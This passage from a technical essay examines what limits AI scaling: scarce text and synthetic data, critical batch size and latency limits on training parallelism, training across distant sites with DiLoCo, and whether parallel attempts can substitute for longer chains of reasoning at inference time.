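But the new methods work by making good use of compute that the old ones would have wasted. Ensembles are also well suited to parallel hardware, because their members don't need to communicate during training. A company with plenty of chips and too little text would therefore have reason to buy more chips, at least for a while. If the estimated 5.17-fold gain also held for frontier models, today's text would be enough for about 27 times as much training compute, since the need for text grows with the square root of compute. At recent rates, training compute would grow that much in two to two and a half years. Kim and colleagues expect the gain to persist with more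 text, but they tested it only up to 1.6 billion tokens, about 25,000 times less than a compute-optimal model with Grok 4's budget would need.

### How efficiently people learn

The case for better algorithms rests largely on how little data people need. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 160 million words in 15 years, or roughly 200 million tokens. A compute-optimal model with Grok 4's compute budget would train on about 200,000 times as many tokens. Sutskever concedes that a 15-year-old knows much less than the model, but says the teenager understands what they do know more deeply and wouldn't make some of the model's mistakes. If people can learn from so little data, a machine should be able to as well, and discovering how might be worth more than a much larger cluster.

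One objection is that evolution has already equipped people to learn certain things. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because human vision is so good. But he thinks evolution explains much less about mathematics and programming, which are too recent for people to have evolved special abilities for them. People still learn these subjects well, which suggests that they have a better general way of learning. This argument is reasonable, but people may be reusing older abilities, such as spatial reasoning, and children also learn from a great deal of sight and sound that a word count leaves out.

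Sutskever also mentions that neurons may do more computing than researchers think. If so, people may learn efficiently partly because the brain is powerful hardware, and a machine that learned equally well might need a lot of computing for each example. He says he has ideas about the missing principle but can't discuss them openly. So the argument gives good reason to think better learning is possible, but not that anyone is close to achieving it or that it would need few chips.

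Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) gives a different reason to doubt that algorithms are a limit separate from compute. Following Sutton, it argues that the most important new algorithms have been general methods for using more compute, and some evidence suggests that researchers need more compute to develop them.

### Using chips to produce data

Epoch AI also considers compute a tighter limit than data. It expects public text and other existing data to last at least a few more years. Reasoning models increasingly learn from material they generate themselves, so training could keep growing even if human text runs out.

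This works best when checking an answer is easier than finding one. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem in 2% of its attempts. In 100 independent attempts, it has an 87% chance of producing at least one correct solution, which the developer can find by running tests. Training the model on that solution makes it more likely to solve similar problems. Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of check to reward successful attempts. In both cases, the developer uses compute to produce training data that nobody had to write. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games entirely by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry trained only on synthetic geometry problems.

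Epoch AI has estimated how much compute it might take to generate synthetic text for pretraining. Suppose an existing model writes the training text for a new one that is trained with ten times as much compute. If both are compute-optimal, the new model has about 3.2 times as many parameters. Epoch AI assumes that the older model can write well enough by reasoning step by step, which takes ten times the usual compute. Writing a token normally takes about two operations per parameter, so each token of finished text takes 2 × 10/3.2, or about 6.3, operations per parameter of the new model. Training on that token takes six, so synthetic text would roughly double the total compute. Epoch AI calls this estimate very speculative, but DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute to simulate games for its Go program AlphaGo Zero as it did to train it.

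Sutskever thinks reinforcement learning wastes a lot of compute. A model may take hundreds of thousands of steps on a task before it gets a single score, so it learns little from each attempt. He expects developers to make more use of value functions, which estimate partway through whether an attempt is going well. A model could then learn to avoid a bad approach without waiting for the final score. But Sutskever also says a model can learn the same things without a value function, only more slowly, which implies that value functions are a substitute for more compute.

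### Where synthetic data may not work

Ordinary writing has no simple test for correctness. Another model can grade an essay, but if its judgments are unreliable, extra compute may stop improving the data. Models trained repeatedly on their own output can also lose much of the variety of human writing, a problem known as model collapse. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had reservations about relying too heavily on synthetic data, although the company had already experimented with a lot of it.

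Mixing human and synthetic text seems to reduce the risk. In one of Kim and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on both did better than the identical model that had written the synthetic text.

Rewriting existing documents is a more modest approach. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Kim, Kotha and colleagues used a language model to rewrite 164,000 web documents up to 32 times each. Adding the rewritten versions to the training data helped as much as having 1.48 times as much real text, and more rewriting seemed unlikely to help much. Inserting explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next helped as much as having 1.80 times as much real text.

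Llama 3.1 8B, which produced this text, was trained on trillions of tokens, so some of the gain may come from knowledge in its training data. Kim and colleagues argue that this does not explain all of the gain. Qin and colleagues' extrapolation suggests that paraphrasing is ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more. But they used a weaker model with 1.7 billion parameters to write the paraphrases, and a stronger one might do better.

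Reinforcement learning needs problems for models to practise on. Sutskever says that AI companies have teams that build these problems, often taking inspiration from public benchmarks. He suspects that this helps explain why models do so well on benchmarks but still make basic mistakes in practical work. He compares them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and ends up with a worse career than one who practised for 100. If this is right, companies can use chips to produce answers, but they will still need a wide range of good problems and a way for models to learn more from each one.

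Models have nevertheless improved greatly at mathematics, where computers can check proofs. In September 2025, *AI in 2030* listed proving a substantial new theorem without help among the tasks on which AI had improved little with scaling. By November 2026, AI systems had proved VP ≠ VNP. The proof doesn't show whether chips or algorithms mattered more, because companies had both increased their computing power and improved their training methods in the meantime.

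## How far one training run can be spread over chips

People who see parallel hardware as the limit on AI expect extra chips to keep making training runs faster or larger, while those who see serial steps as the limit expect these gains to stop at some point. The second group's reason is that some steps in training must happen in order. Computing the gradients means going through the model's layers in sequence, forward and then back. The updates must also happen one after another, since each adjusts the parameters that the previous one produced.

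A compute-optimal model with Grok 4's compute budget would have 2 trillion parameters and train on 41 trillion tokens. With 4 million tokens per update, that takes about 10 million updates, one after another. If the model has 100 layers with two matrix multiplications each, an update needs 200 multiplications in a row for the forward pass and 200 for the backward pass. The whole run then has about 4 billion consecutive multiplications, and finishing in three months leaves 1.9 milliseconds for each.

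A company with more chips can shorten a training run in two ways. It can process more tokens per update, so the run needs fewer updates, or it can divide each update among more chips, so each update finishes sooner.

### Why larger batches stop helping

The gradient computed from a batch is an estimate of the gradient for all the text. Suppose the true gradient for some parameter is 1, and the gradients from single examples scatter around it with a standard deviation of 100. Averaging over 100 examples leaves a typical error of 10, so the estimate is mostly noise and often has the wrong sign. With 10,000 examples the error is 1, and with a million it is 0.1. The estimate is then close to the true gradient, and doubling the batch would barely improve it.

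McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. For a single parameter, let g be the true gradient, σ the standard deviation between examples, and h the curvature, which measures how fast the gradient changes as the parameter moves. An update with step size ε and a batch of B examples changes the loss on average by

−εg² + ½ε²h(g² + σ²/B)

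The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the cost of overshooting, which noise makes worse. Choosing the best step size gives

improvement per update = (g²/2h) / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = σ²/g²

In the example, B_noise is 10,000. A batch of 1,000 gives 9% of the largest possible improvement per update, 10,000 gives half, and 100,000 gives 91%. With many parameters, B_noise is the sum of their gradient variances divided by the sum of their squared gradients, if the curvature is the same in every direction. McCandlish and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic but found the simpler formula close enough to be useful.

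For a whole run, the theory links the number of updates S to the number of tokens E needed to reach a given loss:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the number of updates with enormous batches, and E_min is the number of tokens with tiny ones. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min. If a model needs at least a million updates and at least 4 trillion tokens, its critical batch size is 4 million tokens, and the formula gives these results:

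| Tokens per update | Updates | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 million | 5 trillion |
| 4 million | 2 million | 8 trillion |
| 16 million | 1.25 million | 20 trillion |
| 64 million | 1.06 million | 68 trillion |

If each chip handles a fixed number of tokens per update, each row needs four times as many chips as the one above. The first fourfold increase cuts training time by 60%. The last cuts it by only 15% and uses 3.4 times as much compute.

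McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks, and it predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. Useful batches ranged from tens of thousands of images for a photo classifier to millions of time steps for a program that played the video game Dota 2. The noise scale rose during training as the loss fell, so a batch that is too large at the start of a run may be efficient later.

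### How the critical batch size grows

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, extended this theory to larger language models. The better a model is, the more examples it takes to detect its remaining errors. They therefore expect the critical batch size to be inversely proportional to the loss that training could still remove, which means it grows roughly with the sixth root of compute. Experiments from the same year suggested faster growth. Researchers at DeepSeek found that the best batch size grows with about the cube root of compute. Zhang and colleagues, whose result appears in Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, put the critical size at 17.75 × D^0.47 tokens for a run on D tokens.

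| Estimate | Growth for 100 times the compute | Batch for the 41-trillion-token run |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth root of compute | 2.2-fold | Depends on the starting point |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3-fold | 44 million tokens |
| DeepSeek | 4.5-fold | 158 million tokens |

The figures in the last column are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, so they mainly show how much the estimates differ. DeepSeek measured the batch size that gave the best model, which may differ from the critical batch size, and trained many of its models on more than 20 tokens per parameter.

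Merrill, Arora and colleagues (*Critical Batch Size Revisited*, 2025) measured the critical batch size more directly. They took saved copies of two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, from different points in training. They started several short runs from each copy with different batch sizes, scaling the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) with the square root of the batch size. After 2 billion tokens, they looked for the largest batch size whose loss was within 0.01 of the loss for every smaller size.

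For both models, the critical batch size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 17 million tokens. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower, and for the larger model it did not follow the same trend. One likely reason is that the 2018 theory assumes plain gradient descent, whereas developers train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the adjustment for each parameter.

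Merrill and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter model in three ways, each time on 608 billion tokens followed by a final stage of 50 billion.

| Tokens per update | Updates saved | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million throughout | – | 2.5486 |
| Raised from 4 to 8 to 17 million | 43% | 2.5433 |
| 17 million throughout | 75% | 2.5506 |

Even the run that used large batches from the start ended with a training loss only 0.002 higher than the small-batch run. The small-batch run did somewhat better than both larger-batch runs on a set of question-answering tasks, so larger batches may have slightly hurt performance in a way that the training loss doesn't reflect.

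The plateau is less certain than the rise. At 17 million tokens per update, two billion tokens allow only about 120 updates, so a larger batch might have caught up given more time. Merrill and colleagues chose the tolerance of 0.01 arbitrarily. They also found it unclear whether their curve fits Zhang's law, under which longer runs can use larger batches.

Work from 2026 hasn't settled this. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) agrees with Merrill and colleagues that model size matters little, and finds that the number of updates needed at each batch size depends mainly on the number of training tokens. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), models trained on 10.4 billion tokens reached almost the same loss with batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens, once the learning rate was right for each batch size. The loss with the largest batch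 was only 0.004 higher, though that batch was about twice the size that Zhang's law gives for that many training tokens.

*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) challenges the 2018 formula, in which a larger batch always needs more tokens to reach a given loss. Many developers now keep the learning rate constant for most of a run and lower it only at the end. During the constant phase, Zhou and colleagues found that small batches needed fewer tokens to reach a modest loss, but larger ones needed fewer to reach a low loss. They propose an optimal batch size that rises as the loss falls. However, they fitted their curves using the same learning rate for every batch size. Small batches usually need a lower learning rate to reach a low loss, so this choice may explain part of the result.

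Developers have already used batches larger than 17 million tokens. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that raised its batch in six steps from 1 million to 25 million tokens while training on about 2 trillion tokens. The model had 23 billion parameters and used 3 billion of them for each token. The loss kept falling after the last increase, but without a matching run at a smaller batch, we can't tell whether 25 million was still efficient.

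The difference between these results matters for larger runs. A run with a hundred times the compute needs ten times the text. If the critical batch size grows as Zhang and colleagues found, the run needs 3.4 times as many updates. If the critical batch size stays at 17 million tokens, the run needs ten times as many, and each update has to finish in a tenth of the time to meet the same deadline.

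### Smaller batches for repeated text

A shortage of text makes large batches less useful. Min trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model repeatedly on a billion tokens, tuning the other settings for each batch size. The model reached its best loss, 2.977, with about 260,000 tokens per update, compared with 3.124 at 2.1 million. Rules derived from single-pass training would have given batches three to five times as large as the best one. Min argues that smaller batches did better because their noise makes it harder for the model to memorise the text. Batches below the best size did worse because the additional updates led to overfitting.

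As a result, adding GPUs to enlarge the batch can make the model worse even when training time is fixed. When Min allowed time for 8,000 updates, a large batch on 64 GPUs gave the lowest loss, but with time for 32,000 updates, a smaller batch on 16 GPUs did better.

Min extrapolates to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion different tokens. The best schedule would take about 214 passes over the data and 340 million updates, which would take 22.6 years on 6,144 H100s. These figures are illustrative, since the experiments used at most 3 billion tokens and the best batch size grew with the amount of text.

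### Moving data within and between chips

The other way to use more chips is to divide each update into smaller pieces, but eventually the chips spend more time moving data than calculating. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications and moves about 3n² numbers, two matrices in and one out. That is about n/3 multiplications for each number moved, so chips do less arithmetic per number as the matrices get smaller.

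Erdil and Schneider-Joseph compare the time an H100 needs for arithmetic with the time it needs to move data when multiplying two n × n matrices of 8-bit numbers. The chip can do 10¹⁵ multiplications (each with an addition) per second and move 3.35 trillion bytes per second to and from its memory. At n = 896, the arithmetic and the data movement each take about 0.7 microseconds. At n = 448, the arithmetic takes 0.09 microseconds and the data movement 0.18, so the arithmetic units are idle half the time.

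The same thing happens between chips, where the links are much slower. A matrix multiplication resembles a solid block, with arithmetic proportional to its volume and data movement proportional to its surface. If eight times as many chips share the block, each piece has half the length, width and height, so each chip does an eighth of the arithmetic but moves a quarter of the data. Once data movement limits the speed, eight times the chips make the update only about four times as fast, and utilisation halves. Cutting the block in all three directions moves much less data than slicing it in one direction, which is one reason large runs combine several of the four ways of dividing the work.

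Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built these costs into a simulation that searches for the fastest way to divide a three-month run. They counted a run as inefficient once utilisation dropped below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. For models that use all their parameters for every token, the threshold depends on the hardware as follows:

| Hardware | Largest efficient run |
|---|---|
| H100s in servers of eight | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
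| The same, with all delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| The same, with the fast server links connecting every chip | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |

The threshold for the older A100 is 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, slightly higher than for the H100, because Nvidia increased the H100's arithmetic speed more than its bandwidth. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified formula, doubling a chip's arithmetic speed alone would cut the largest efficient run to a sixteenth of its size. Doubling arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and network bandwidth together would quadruple it.

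Their assumption about batch size matters even more than the hardware. With Zhang's law, the threshold for H100s rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and with DeepSeek's law to 3 × 10³³. The simulation is optimistic in other ways, since it ignores chip failures and assumes routers spread tokens perfectly evenly among experts.

### The latency limit

Bandwidth problems reduce efficiency, but latency sets a firm limit on how much training can be done in a fixed time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that a matrix multiplication on an A100 takes at least about 4.5 microseconds, however small the matrices. Exchanging results with other chips also takes microseconds, so they assume 9 microseconds for each multiplication and its exchange together.

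A model with 100 layers needs at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds, per update. Three months is about 7.8 million seconds, which leaves time for 2.2 billion updates. With 4 million tokens each, the model can process 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for about 4 × 10¹⁴ parameters. As a formula:

parameters = (batch / layers) × training time / (80 × latency)

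The 80 is the product of the four multiplications per layer and the 20 tokens per parameter. At six operations per parameter per token, the total is 6 × (4.3 × 10¹⁴) × (8.6 × 10¹⁵), or about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. That is a thousand times the training compute at which utilisation starts to fall on H100s.

Adding chips does not raise this limit. Dividing a multiplication among eight times as many chips reduces the data each chip moves, but it doesn't shorten the fixed delay of 9 microseconds. The update still takes 3.6 milliseconds and the extra chips sit idle, as with the serial part of a program in Amdahl's law.

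In Min's simulation of H100 GPUs, splitting a 70-billion-parameter model across eight times as many GPUs, both within and between layers, made each update only 3.75 times as fast. Splitting it further did not make updates any faster.

Better hardware could raise the latency limit. Because compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, halving the latency would allow four times as much compute. But Epoch AI reports that since 2017 latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of hardware performance. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think that technology similar to today's could probably cut latency to a tenth at best, which would raise the limit a hundredfold.

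Doubling the batch size or halving the number of layers raises the limit on training compute fourfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph hold the ratio of batch size to layers constant because they expect both to grow at similar rates. But if the critical batch size stays at 17 million tokens, the ratio will fall as models gain layers. They fitted a rough rule to the models from Hoffmann and colleagues' study, in which a model with N parameters has 3.67 × (N/10⁶)^0.27 layers. The rule gives about 120 layers for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126, and almost 700 for a model with 260 trillion parameters. With almost 700 layers and 17 million tokens per update, the limit is about 8 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is lower than their estimate even though the batch is four times as large. However, Hoffmann and colleagues never tested whether models need to be this deep, and wider models with fewer layers might do nearly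 as well.

### The largest runs and networks of 2026

Today's runs are well below both limits. Training Grok 4 used a fortieth of the 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at which utilisation would start to fall on H100s, and a 40,000th of the 2 × 10³¹ FLOP at the latency limit. If training compute keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, the largest run will reach the first limit about two and a half years after Grok 4 and the second about seven years after it.

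The supply of chips also keeps runs below these limits. An H100 sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second does about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in three months. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 6.4 million H100s, more than four times the capacity of Colossus 2. A run at the latency limit would need about 7 billion H100s, hundreds of times the number of AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that even a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices. Companies will probably run short of chips or money long before they reach the latency limit.

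Newer networks should also raise the efficiency threshold. Nvidia's B300 has about 2.3 times the H100's speed on 16-bit arithmetic, 2.4 times its memory bandwidth and twice its usual network bandwidth between servers. In the simplified formula, these changes roughly triple the largest efficient run, to about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Racks that connect 72 GPUs with fast links should raise the threshold further, since they are closer to the simulated case in which those links connect every chip.

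These are still calculations, and public measurements at the largest scale are scarce. Min cites reports of 32,000 GPUs for Meta's Llama 4 and about 100,000 H100s for xAI's Grok 3, but chip counts don't show how efficiently the chips worked. Tao and colleagues published detailed speeds for B300s, but used at most 512 of them.

### Training across distant sites

A company that can't get enough power in one place may want to spread a run over several sites. Light in a fibre takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres, more than the 1.9 milliseconds available per multiplication in the 41-trillion-token run. Sites that far apart can't share the work of individual layers, but each can hold a full copy of the model and train on different text.

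With ordinary data parallelism, the sites would have to exchange a gradient for each of the 2 trillion parameters at every update, or every 0.76 seconds. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated a 1,000-kilometre fibre link and found that one wavelength of light carries about 52 billion 16-bit values per second. At that rate, one exchange would take 38 seconds, so the sites would need at least 50 wavelengths to keep up.

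DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, makes the exchange much less frequent. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of updates, then sends the total change in each parameter. Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and after 24 updates has fallen to 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at another, an average change of −0.08. A second optimiser treats this average as a gradient and adds momentum, so parameters that keep moving in one direction move a little further. Both sites then continue from the result.

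A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends different parts of the model at different times, rounds each value to 4 bits and lets training continue during the exchange. In Reddy's simulation, one wavelength carries 158 billion 5-bit values per second. At that rate, sending the change in 2 trillion parameters takes 13 seconds, less than the 18 seconds that 24 updates take, so a single wavelength would be enough.

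*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes a training method in which sites don't have to wait for each other. The team divided the chips into eight groups, each with its own copy of the model, and divided the model into 24 parts. At each step, a central program collects one part from whichever groups are ready, waits briefly for slower groups, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. The method used about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism. The table compares average benchmark scores, in percent.

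| Model | Text, ordinary | Text, decoupled | Images, ordinary | Images, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion parameters | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| 5 billion, with simulated chip failures | 69.7 | 69.8 | 59.4 | 58.6 |
| Expert model, 2.8 billion parameters in use | 68.4 | 67.9 | 54.9 | 55.1 |

The gaps were about as large as the differences between runs of the same method, so any loss of quality was small. Models with up to 9 billion parameters gave similar results.

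The failure test simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, so one fails about every 26 seconds. With ordinary training, the cluster spent 58% of its time on useful work, even when it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Splitting the chips into eight separate groups raised this to 88%, because a failure interrupted only one group. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation leaves out such failures, which could become a serious problem in large clusters well before latency does.

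Rounding and missed exchanges can still raise the final loss. Reddy measured this with four sites training a tiny network of 22,000 parameters. Sending 5 bits per value raised the loss by 0.4%, 4 bits by 1.8% and 3 bits by 5.2%. Missing a tenth of the exchanges raised it by about 2.4%. Over 640 rounds, the increase for 4 bits grew to 86% because the sites' copies drifted from the central one. The increase disappeared when the central copy used the same rounded values as the sites. A language model with 70 million parameters tolerated even 1 bit per value, but only during early training, when large errors matter less.

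More sites may also reduce quality. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), IsoLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo, scaled better than the original as the number of groups grew with total compute held fixed. The experiment used a model with 178 million parameters, so how either method behaves with dozens of large sites is unknown.

DiLoCo mostly solves the problems of bandwidth and failures. It does little to shorten the chain of updates, because each site still makes its updates in order. Adding sites has much the same effect as enlarging the batch. Min tried DiLoCo and similar methods to keep the benefits of small batches on repeated text while using more GPUs, but found no clear or consistent improvement.

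### Measurements that would settle the question

Repeating Merrill and colleagues' test on a frontier model late in training would be the most useful measurement. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, ten test runs of 20 billion tokens each would take 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 0.5% of the compute used for Grok 4. Epoch AI suspects that leading companies already have such results but haven't published them. If the critical batch size after 40 trillion tokens of training is still around 17 million tokens, companies will soon have to rely on making each update faster, and serial steps will become a serious constraint. If it is 40 million or more, they can keep adding chips for much longer.

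Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also call for experiments that vary the depth and width of models while keeping compute the same. If a model with 100 layers can match one with 300, the latency limit rises by a factor of nine. They want similar data on models with many experts, because those might allow larger batches and because most published theory assumes that models use every parameter for every token.

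To test training across distant sites, someone would need to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters twice, once at a single site and once across several with DiLoCo, and compare the final losses. The simplest test of whether adding chips still speeds up training is to time the same model on 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips, first with a fixed batch size and then with the batch size growing in proportion to the number of chips. The fixed-batch runs would show how much data movement slows training, and the growing-batch runs would show how much computation the larger batches waste, provided each run continued to the same loss.

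## Whether parallel attempts can replace longer reasoning

A company running a trained model also has to choose between parallel and serial computation. It can spend a million tokens on one long chain of thought or on 100 separate attempts of 10,000 tokens each. With enough chips, the attempts can run at the same time, but each token in the long chain can only be generated after the one before it. If many attempts do as well as one long chain with the same total number of tokens, a company can get better answers by buying more chips, without a longer wait. Otherwise, the speed of a single chain limits what a model can do by a deadline.

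### Voting, checking and refining

The simplest parallel method is majority voting. A model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and a program returns the most common final answer. In best-of-n, a checker picks one of n attempts. The checker may be a program that runs tests, a proof checker, or another model that scores answers.

In sequential refinement, the model reads its previous attempt, looks for mistakes and writes a new one, so the attempts must run one after another. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes this from longer thinking within a single answer. A model may be good at one and bad at the other. Early work from 2023 found that language models could not correct their own finished solutions, so repeated attempts in sequence did worse than independent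 ones.

### The arithmetic of many attempts

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success per attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |

Parallel attempts therefore work well on problems that a model can occasionally solve, and badly on problems far beyond it. An average success rate can hide this difference. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts across a benchmark because it solves half the problems 2% of the time and never solves the other half. A hundred attempts at each problem would then solve about 43% of the problems, rather than the 63% expected if every problem had a 1% success rate. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, correct for this by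 modelling how difficulty varies between problems.

Repeated attempts also change which model is the better choice. One answer from a model with 70 billion parameters takes about as much compute as 100 equally long answers from a model with 700 million. If the large model solves a problem half the time, the small one needs only a 0.7% chance per attempt to match it. Roberts and colleagues fitted their formulas to 106 models with up to 901 million parameters, and found that when compute must also cover repeated attempts, it is better to train smaller models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. But they counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, which assumes that someone can tell which attempt is right.

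A correct answer among 100 attempts is useful only if the user can identify it. If the model is right 1% of the time, the user can't find the correct answer by picking the most common one, unless the wrong answers are scattered very widely. If 40% of attempts are correct and no single wrong answer appears in more than 10%, the most common answer among 100 attempts is almost always right. But if 40% are still correct and 45% make the same mistake, running more attempts makes that mistake more likely to be the most common answer.

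Imperfect checkers also limit what parallel attempts can achieve. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If 1% of attempts are correct, then among 100 attempts it accepts about one right answer and one wrong one. Making 10,000 attempts produces more accepted answers, but still only about half are right. If only 0.01% of attempts are correct, about 99% of the accepted answers are wrong.

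### Long tasks and accumulated mistakes

Independent attempts also become less useful as tasks get longer. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it completes t steps with probability p^t. At 99% per step, it completes 69 steps in about half of its attempts, 690 steps in about one in 1,000, and 1,380 steps in about one in a million.

Repeating each step should take much less compute than repeating the whole task. If the model does each step three times and takes a majority vote, and its mistakes are independent, accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.97%. It then completes all 690 steps correctly 81% of the time, using three times the compute of a single attempt.

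Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received some words and had to add their values to a running total. With the same number of tokens per turn, Gemma3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, either wrote a chain of thought or gave many direct answers that were put to a vote. Voting was only slightly better than a single direct answer and did not match the chain of thought.

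The likely reason is that the direct answers shared their mistakes, whereas the arithmetic above assumes independent mistakes. The experiment is also a hard test for voting, because the attempts contained no reasoning. It didn't compare 20 short chains of thought with one long one, and Sinha and colleagues note that voting is highly competitive in mathematics and common-sense reasoning.

Still, writing out the steps helped a great deal. When asked to answer directly, even the biggest models tested could not reliably add more than about six values in one turn. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. Adding a list needs little serial depth in theory, so the researchers repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which probably need more. Without reasoning, the models couldn't multiply even two matrices.

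They also found that early errors can cause later ones when a model works sequentially. When they planted wrong totals in the conversation history, models that answered directly made more mistakes in later turns, and larger models were no more resistant. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem.

### Experiments that favour longer reasoning

In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason for a requested number of tokens. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.0003 for every token above or below the target. On mathematics problems, accuracy rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the reasoning length doubled.

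They then compared longer chains with majority votes over shorter ones, using the same total number of tokens. Voting was almost always worse, although it raised accuracy by more than 10% in some cases. Liu and colleagues' case for serial computation in mathematics relies partly on this comparison. The comparison is fair but limited, because the model was small, it had been trained to make good use of each length, and its chains had at most a few thousand tokens.

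*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) makes the broadest comparison. It tested five open models with three, six or nine independent attempts, and with the same number of refinement steps, allowing up to 4,096 tokens for each attempt or step. The tests were the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Refinement was more accurate in 43 of the 45 comparisons, tied in one and was less accurate in one. The table gives accuracy in percent with six refinement steps, followed by accuracy with six independent attempts.

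| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 56.7 / 53.3 | 60.0 / 46.7 | 60.6 / 57.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.7 / 56.7 | 60.0 / 53.3 | 72.7 / 71.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 73.3 / 50.0 | 66.7 / 30.0 | 65.7 / 63.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3 / 40.0 | 76.7 / 30.0 | 80.3 / 68.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 80.0 / 66.7 | 63.3 / 43.3 | 74.8 / 73.7 |

The largest gaps are probably due more to the token limit than to the use of parallel attempts. A hard AIME problem can take a model well over 4,096 tokens. An independent attempt that reaches the limit ends without an answer, whereas a refinement step can continue where the last one stopped. Qwen's developers report that Qwen3-235B scores 70.3% on AIME 2025 with a single answer and without such a tight limit. That is more than twice its score here with six independent attempts, and not far below its score with six refinement steps.

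The paper's figures are also inconsistent in places. GPT-OSS-120B scores 66.7% on AIME 2024 with six steps in the main results, but no more than 56.7% in a separate comparison of voting rules, the same as its score with independent attempts. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so many of the smaller gaps amount to one or two problems. The experiment does show that a model should have enough room to finish a line of reasoning before any compute goes to a second attempt. It is much weaker evidence that refinement beats independent attempts that have room to finish.

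Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked solutions and used a simple method to lengthen its reasoning. Whenever the model was about to stop, they could add the word "Wait" to its text, which often led it to recheck its work. This raised its score on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 problems to 17, and then the gains levelled off. Overriding the stop too many times sent the model into repetitive loops.

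A vote over 64 answers from the original model didn't match the performance of the model that had been trained further. Muennighoff and colleagues took this as support for sequential reasoning, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of longer thinking from that of the extra training.

### Experiments that favour parallel attempts

The same paper also contains evidence for parallel search. When Muennighoff and colleagues allowed the trained model up to 512 steps of reasoning, it exceeded its context window on 12 of the 30 problems, and its score fell sharply. They also ran 16 parallel lines of reasoning, using a second model to score each step and direct effort to the promising lines. In that test, parallel search improved more with extra computation than either plain voting or longer reasoning, though the token counts exclude the scoring model's computation.

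*Scaling over Scaling* (2025) reports that parallel attempts clearly outperformed sequential refinement on the same budget. On AIME 2024, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 53.3% with 32 parallel attempts and 30.0% with sequential refinement, which was no better than its starting score. Parallel attempts also scored higher on every other benchmark, and with a model of 7 billion parameters. The paper's explanation is that independent attempts explore more varied solutions, while refinement can carry an early mistake forward.

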